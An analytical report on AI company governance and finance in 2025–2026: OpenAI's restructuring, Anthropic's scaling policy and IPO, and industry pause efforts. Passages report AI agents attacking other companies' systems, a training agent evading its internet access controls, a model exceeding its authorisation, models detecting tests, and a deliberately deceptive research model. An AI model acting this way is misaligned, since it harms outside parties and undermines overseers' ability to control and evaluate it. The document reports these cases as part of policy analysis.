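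The exchange helps the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and hurts it if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Suppose the old caps had totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, ignoring the extra shares. Not For Private Gain describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the foundation can now start spending sooner.

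Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the company's directors and remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds three main conditions on safety, and Delaware required much the same:

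- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee must have an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

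The first condition is much stricter than ordinary public benefit status because it forbids the balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires. A director who voted to launch a risky model to hit a revenue target would violate the company's founding document.

Enforcing it is harder, because directors rarely record that they launched a product for commercial reasons, and OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety decisions. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards, although the agreement requires a second foundation-only director within a year of the conversion. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any dedicated staff. It also questions whether anyone told the committee about warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The foundation could also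 give up its special shares if it gave California 21 days' notice.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against his claim. Kolter said his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. He did not say publicly how long the delays lasted, so they may have had very little effect on the company.

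Another dispute concerns how OpenAI words its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence in 2024 and removed any mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) linked the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The change probably matters less than it sounds, because the agreement with California relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the conversion did not change, and because the safety conditions are more specific than any version of the statement.

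### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposals to take control of it. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. By then he owned a rival company, xAI. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 conversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

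On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022.

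Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a different appeal, by xAI, in a trade secrets case. The verdict leaves OpenAI's structure in place but does not settle whether the founders were entitled to build a commercial company on top of a charity. For now, the main legal limits on that structure are the conditions the two attorneys general negotiated.

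### Does the mission need this much money?

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had to become more commercial because advanced AI requires vast funding, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI also argued that the conversion would let it raise the capital its mission requires. Altman says the benefits of AI will reach everyone only if somebody builds enormous amounts of computing and makes it cheap. He says this is why OpenAI buys so much computing while its revenue is still relatively small.

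Critics reply that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI builds it. OpenAI accepted this in its Charter, saying it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. The company is surely right that it could not have built GPT-4 on donations. But OpenAI needs this much capital for its mission only if its presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer or fairer. That may be true if OpenAI is more careful than the companies that would take its place. If it is only as careful as they are, it adds another competitor, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe more likely.

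OpenAI's planned spending on computing has grown very quickly. The company gave investors a target of $600 billion in February 2026, and its July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI has already signed commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article from December. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year.

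Revenue is far lower, and most of the recent figures come from unnamed sources. One told Bloomberg that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Another put that quarter's operating loss at $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). On these numbers, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on the record that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The Journal's unnamed sources say it was still about $50 billion two months later, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, though Reuters could not verify this. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion.

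The Journal's sources blame much of the shortfall on a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, so its size gives a rough idea of what a missed release might cost. If the outlook was about $62 billion a year, the shortfall is around $1 billion a month. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would cover the reported operating losses for about three years if most of it is cash. Delaying a model by a few months would not bankrupt the company. But its investors have paid for rapid growth, and OpenAI wants to sell shares to the public in 2027, so a slow quarter could reduce its valuation by far more than the lost sales.

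## Anthropic: a pledge to pause and a stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, which was one of the most specific promises of restraint in the industry. By the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026, before OpenAI did, the promise depended on how close its competitors were.

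### The race to the top

The founders wanted a company that put safety first, but they also thought it had to build some of the most advanced models in the world. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, published by Vox in July 2023, reports that they believed nobody could lead on safety through theory and papers alone. A Vox reporter watched a researcher, Evan Hubinger, plan an experiment that needed a model capable of deceiving people. His team would create a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, then check whether ordinary safety training removed the deception.

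Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the other half of the argument a "race to the top". If a careful company does well, its competitors will copy its precautions to win the same customers and recruits, so competition favours safety. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the next May. But the British government had also asked developers for such policies before its 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why the others published theirs.

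The main objection is that a careful developer at the frontier is still another competitor. In Gan's model, going from two identical developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The newcomer's example would have to cut the chance by nearly 30% to make up for its own arrival. Even if the newcomer almost stopped its research, the chance would be 57%, still higher than with two developers. But Gan assumes every developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, so the model leaves out the influence the founders were counting on. It also matters what the founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI and helped it go faster, having one fewer competitor might not have gained the world much time.

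Anthropic's early history gives the objection some support. Its unreleased chatbot was reportedly one reason OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022, which suggests that a cautious company can speed up a race without releasing anything.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, which resemble the P1 to P4 levels of the 1976 DNA guidelines. Each level came with security measures and limits on release. Anthropic would test its models during training to see whether they had reached the next level. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

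The commitment applied even if a competitor was ahead. Anthropic allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified. The company said it would consult governments before relaxing its rules in such an emergency.

Anthropic also wrote the levels, ran the tests and could amend the policy, so no outsider could hold the company to it. It softened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it added the clause on relaxing safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Shortly before the launch, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which made the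 standard easier to meet and was part of the reason the safeguards were ready in time.

### Pausing only from the front

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only while the company had a "significant lead" over its competitors. The policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added duties, including regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published plan for improving the company's safeguards.

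Anthropic said that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had hoped in 2023 that governments would turn such policies into law, but most had not. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had also concluded that a company probably couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

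Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told *Time* that the change suggested that methods for judging and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm if there were no fixed thresholds. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

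The condition will also rarely be met if leads stay as short as the recent median of about seven weeks. A competitor can therefore end Anthropic's obligation to pause by catching up, and a reckless competitor is likely to catch up sooner than a careful one.

Race models support part of Anthropic's reasoning. In Gan's model, a lone pause barely slows the other developers but still lowers the risk noticeably, so pausing alone isn't pointless even in this rather pessimistic model. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a different condition, in which a firm slows down for as long as its rival does too. Unlike a promise to pause only when ahead, this gives the rival a reason to slow down.

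Anthropic was still willing to lose business over a principle after the change. In the same month, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then ordered agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was still serious enough in October to appear in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But losing sales by refusing certain uses is a smaller sacrifice than losing a place at the frontier, which a pause in training could cause.

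### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes it more reliable than an interview in some ways. The risk of lawsuits also gives lawyers a reason to list every conceivable danger. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in that of the rocket company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that such long lists are common. A warning that something "could" happen is therefore little indication of how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

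Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, looked for that commitment in the prospectus. He writes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does too. This is consistent with version 3.0, but probably leaves less room for pausing alone, since version 3.0 allows for a pause by a clear leader.

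Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect it to move quickly. In an earlier draft that Reuters saw in September, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the public version, it warned that its own precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

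The conflict is sharpest over using AI to do AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have Claude build its successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Yet Anthropic also lists such research among the dangers. It warns that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. It also admits that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News. The 2023 policy would have required a pause in a very similar situation.

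Anthropic added a more urgent warning a week later, in an amendment of 2 November. It said that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Meeting the definition would bring extra safety rules into force.

### Do businesses buy Claude because it is safe?

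Amodei has argued for years that safety helps sales. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, a company that delays a model to make it safer may recover some of the lost revenue through later sales.

Customers seem to care at least as much about having the newest model as about safety, judging by Anthropic's sales. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the drop mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', though he adds that summer may be a slow season. If customers paid mostly for safety, a few months of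 weaker models would not have hurt the company so much.

Customers could still choose the safer of two equally capable models. But like car buyers, they have most reason to pay for protection against failures that hurt them, and a long pause would mainly reduce risks to everyone else.

Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, and said the returns on this research were unclear. According to The Indian Express, it reported in a separate post that 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during one week in July. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. These figures cover only a single week, and Anthropic chose what to count.

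### Who could order a pause

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover page that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance other interests against shareholders' returns. It also describes several classes of share, which divide control among three groups.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but doesn't run the business. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which says it wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

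The seven founders hold a single special share through a company they own together. It always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. These include the election of three directors, but the share doesn't count in elections for the Trust's four seats. The founders could therefore outvote all the outside shareholders if they wanted to replace those three directors because Anthropic had delayed a profitable model.

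Public shareholders who bought in November split the remaining 49.9% of the votes with earlier investors. They get one vote per share but can't win an ordinary vote against the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further, concluding that they will have "zero voice". Business partners such as Google and Nvidia bought another class of shares in November, which has no vote except where the law requires one.

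On paper, four directors whom shareholders did not elect could halt a model or dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that votes only on limited matters, and employees would probably use these shares to take part. This would give them a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used to bring Altman back in 2023. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and expects it to gain real control only once enough founders have left.

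The structure helps a cautious founder resist impatient shareholders, but it does much less to protect the public if the founder is impatient. Each founder kept shares worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1.8 billion. This gives them a reason to avoid a costly delay. The reason is weaker than it looks, because all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and people that rich may care much less about another billion than about losing to OpenAI.

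OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter on this point, since it forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety. The balancing duty described on Anthropic's cover page makes no exception for safety decisions, so a director who weighed a delay against lost revenue would be doing what the law requires. OpenAI's rule has its own enforcement problems, however.

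### $107 billion raised, $895 billion promised

Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, then raised the price to $83 because investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million shares and the founders sold 23.6 million, for $81.3 billion in total. Business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion privately, bringing the total to $107.3 billion. About $105 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees, and about $280 million went to each founder if they sold equal amounts. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and similar rights, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion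 as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it raised. In the amendment of 2 November, it put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that these totals leave out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

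Some of the money goes to competitors. Rijo puts the commitment to Google's cloud business at $121.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports at least $110 billion for Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, by 2029. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, it would keep paying two of them for computers while they caught up.

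Anthropic may be able to cancel some of its spending commitments. Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion in commitments since late 2025 that Anthropic must pay however its business does. It reported that the total could nearly double if planned and cancellable contracts are included.

The company can still afford a short delay. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. If a safety delay stopped that growth for three months, Anthropic would lose about $3.75 billion of revenue during the delay. Afterwards, its yearly revenue would be $30 billion lower than without the delay, until it caught up. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the money raised in the listing, it could pay the next year's commitments about three times over without selling anything.

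Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Observer explains that $94.3 billion of this was a charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The loss is therefore not a sign that the company is about to run out of cash. In the third quarter, its operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and it spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice.

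A long pause would be harder for Anthropic to sustain. Business Today puts the payments due by 2030 at more than $450 billion. After the first year's $70 billion, that leaves roughly $120 billion a year, about one and a half times the revenue Anthropic was earning in October. The company has therefore committed itself to growing quickly, and it expects most of the growth to come from new models. Yeni Şafak also quotes an Epoch AI estimate that freely available models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones. If Anthropic paused for much longer than that, its customers could get similar models elsewhere almost for free.

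### Taking as long as safety requires

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety requires. The promise did not depend on Anthropic having a lead over competitors, so taken literally it goes further than version 3.0 and returns to something like its 2023 commitment. But it is a chief executive's public statement, and Anthropic had withdrawn a more detailed written promise nine months earlier. Anthropic also decides what safety requires, and it admits in the draft prospectus that its tests have a "significant limitation", because a model may detect when it is being tested.

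Anthropic's recent releases are weak evidence either way. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it announced its price range. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* calls them its first frontier models since Amodei's September appeal, although Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after that appeal. The company said both new models had passed rigorous safety tests and that it had built new monitoring tools before the release. It offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, which limits misuse and gives up some sales. But since the public version uses the same underlying model, this restricts who can use certain abilities without slowing their development.

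Anthropic would provide better evidence if it held back a finished model for safety while a competitor was level or ahead. Version 3.0 doesn't require a delay in that case, so only the promise would explain it. Outsiders could recognise such a delay if Anthropic published the date each model finished training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and said what it was waiting for. A pause after a security breach would be weaker evidence, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has strong commercial and legal reasons to stop anyway.

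The warning about accelerated progress may test the promise sooner. If Anthropic meets its own definition of accelerated progress, it could add the extra safeguards before going further, even if this takes months. It could also decide the definition was too broad and narrow it, as it did with the security standard just before Claude Opus 4. There might be good technical reasons for the change, but if it came just as the rule began to cost Anthropic money, it would be strong evidence that the promise doesn't bind the company.

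As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, so investors will see much of what a delay costs. The founders have enough votes to accept that cost, so they could not blame shareholders if they released a model over their outside evaluators' objections to protect a quarter's growth.

OpenAI has so far chosen not to list its shares. Business Today reports that Altman said the company had postponed its share sale to deal with safety concerns, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both reasons may be true. If OpenAI lists in 2027, investors will be able to compare the two companies' growth every quarter, and a developer that slows down alone will immediately look worse.

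## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

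No leading laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company kept improving GPT-4. Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released its first chatbot in November. Google trained Gemini Ultra, which probably used more computing power than GPT-4, and announced it in December. No model overtook GPT-4 until February 2024, so no stronger product appeared during the six months anyway, but competitors used that time to catch up.

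Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now supports a slowdown but argues that a pause made little sense in 2023. In his view, the models of the time had little ability to act as agents or deceive people, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But the 2023 letter calling for a pause also asked laboratories to agree on common safety rules and governments to build up their oversight. Neither task required better models, and both could have helped the companies that wanted to slow down in 2026.

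### A withheld model and a letter from employees

Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale from February to June 2026. Members of a consortium called Project Glasswing could use a preview to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI did not wait, and by June its GPT-5.5 Pro was about level with Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index.

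In June Anthropic proposed a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause AI development together (Quartz, 2026). The company gave few details. It cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said developers would need a credible way to show they were complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

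In July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, the most serious of several such incidents that summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company also endorsed the idea, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the need for a slowdown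 "at some point in the future".

OpenAI announced a more specific pause on 18 August. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning meant for products on its latest models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and it follows pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Brockman later said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around that time, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

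On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Neither company said how much its pause cost, and neither stopped selling any product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and xAI had released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Both companies that paused had recently lost control of agents, so they had reason to pause regardless of what their rivals did.

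### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. In its full form, a model would build the next one with no human involvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like July's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

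The first step of Amodei's plan was for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working on site. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

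Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Microsoft's Nadella backed a slowdown as long as a handful of organisations didn't control it.

Altman went further two days later, in posts quoted in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine mal* (2026). He wrote that the companies' existing safety frameworks covered the release of finished models and neglected what could go wrong during development. He said OpenAI now wrote an explicit safety case before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. He thought progress should be slower than it could be, and that American competition was no excuse for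 recklessness.

Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He also cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But customers' caution does little to protect third parties, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

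### OpenAI stops work and shelves a model

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. It kept its existing products on sale. It set no end date for the pause and said it would resume when it was confident of its new safeguards.

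Altman and Brockman wrote in November that this pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They gave no figure. OpenAI's rivals did not wait, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

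OpenAI's decision to withhold a nearly finished model while Anthropic was ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis index was probably the most commercially demanding act of restraint in 2026. The decision was partly self-interested, because businesses have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another attack on outsiders would have brought more lawsuits. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident. But a company that cared only about its October sales could have released the model with a warning.

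### Six weeks at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and control its behaviour better. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

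Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, although Tech Trenches describes the pause as covering only some newer models.

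Anthropic's six-week delay was a little shorter than the median lead of a top model in recent years. Amodei called it substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, Anthropic gave up roughly an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China. OpenAI responded the same day with its own proposals but did not match the delay.

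Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining starts. But the delay is more credible because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month, to protect the model from theft, in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would have exposed the company to lawsuits. Anthropic had therefore decided on a delay before its shares were trading, so the November announcement was not entirely new.

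### Did releases slow down?

The table compares the main releases in the 12 weeks before Amodei's first essay with those in the 12 weeks after it, for the three developers with the highest-scoring models.

| Developer | 20 June to 11 September | 12 September to 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (24 July), Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (late September), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
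| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | GPT-6.2 (by the end of November); GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September, limited access); four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November |

Argon may be one of Google's four, and the table omits some of the summer's smaller updates, so it can't show that releases sped up. But it shows no sign of a slowdown except at OpenAI. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 53 to 58 within three weeks of the essay, and the new top model was Anthropic's.

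Release dates are a poor measure of what happened in the laboratories that autumn, because developers had done much of the work on these models earlier. A pretraining run that starts in January instead of November will affect releases in 2027. But METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that estimate is right, Anthropic may still be moving faster than it was in 2025, despite delaying one run.

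### Who gained from the slowdown talk?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but notes that Dario Amodei was winning the race and about to sell shares when he asked for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the rules he wants. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel.

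Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay, closing 15.9% higher on 30 November, at $106.45. This added about $190 billion to the company's value and more than $3 billion to each founder's stake. It's hard to say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Shares were up only 5 to 7% earlier in the day, and index funds had to buy them at the close because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, apparently because Amodei had written that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it used to buy. Some investors therefore seem to have taken the essay as good news about Claude.

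OpenAI's delay in going public is weak evidence of restraint because, although safety may have decided the matter, the company also had other good reasons to wait. In an interview published on 15 September, Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public and cited the work OpenAI had to do on safety (Garfinkle, 2026, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and technology shares were volatile, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 (Financial Express, 2026, in *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*).

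The postponement also didn't stop any training. Staying private means OpenAI doesn't have to publish the cost of a pause every quarter, which could make pausing easier, but it lost $39 billion in 2025 and still has to keep its private investors happy (Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026)). SoftBank, one of those investors, took the earliest loss when its shares dropped 13% in a day after the June reports. In September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. Its latest round valued it at $1.25 trillion, still 47% more than in March.

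Customers seem to have been less forgiving than investors. OpenAI's revenue reportedly stalled in October and November, after it paused work and shelved a model, while Anthropic kept releasing models and growing. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the stall on GPT-6.2, not the shelved model, so the comparison doesn't prove that restraint caused the difference, but it does suggest that customers did not reward OpenAI for being careful.

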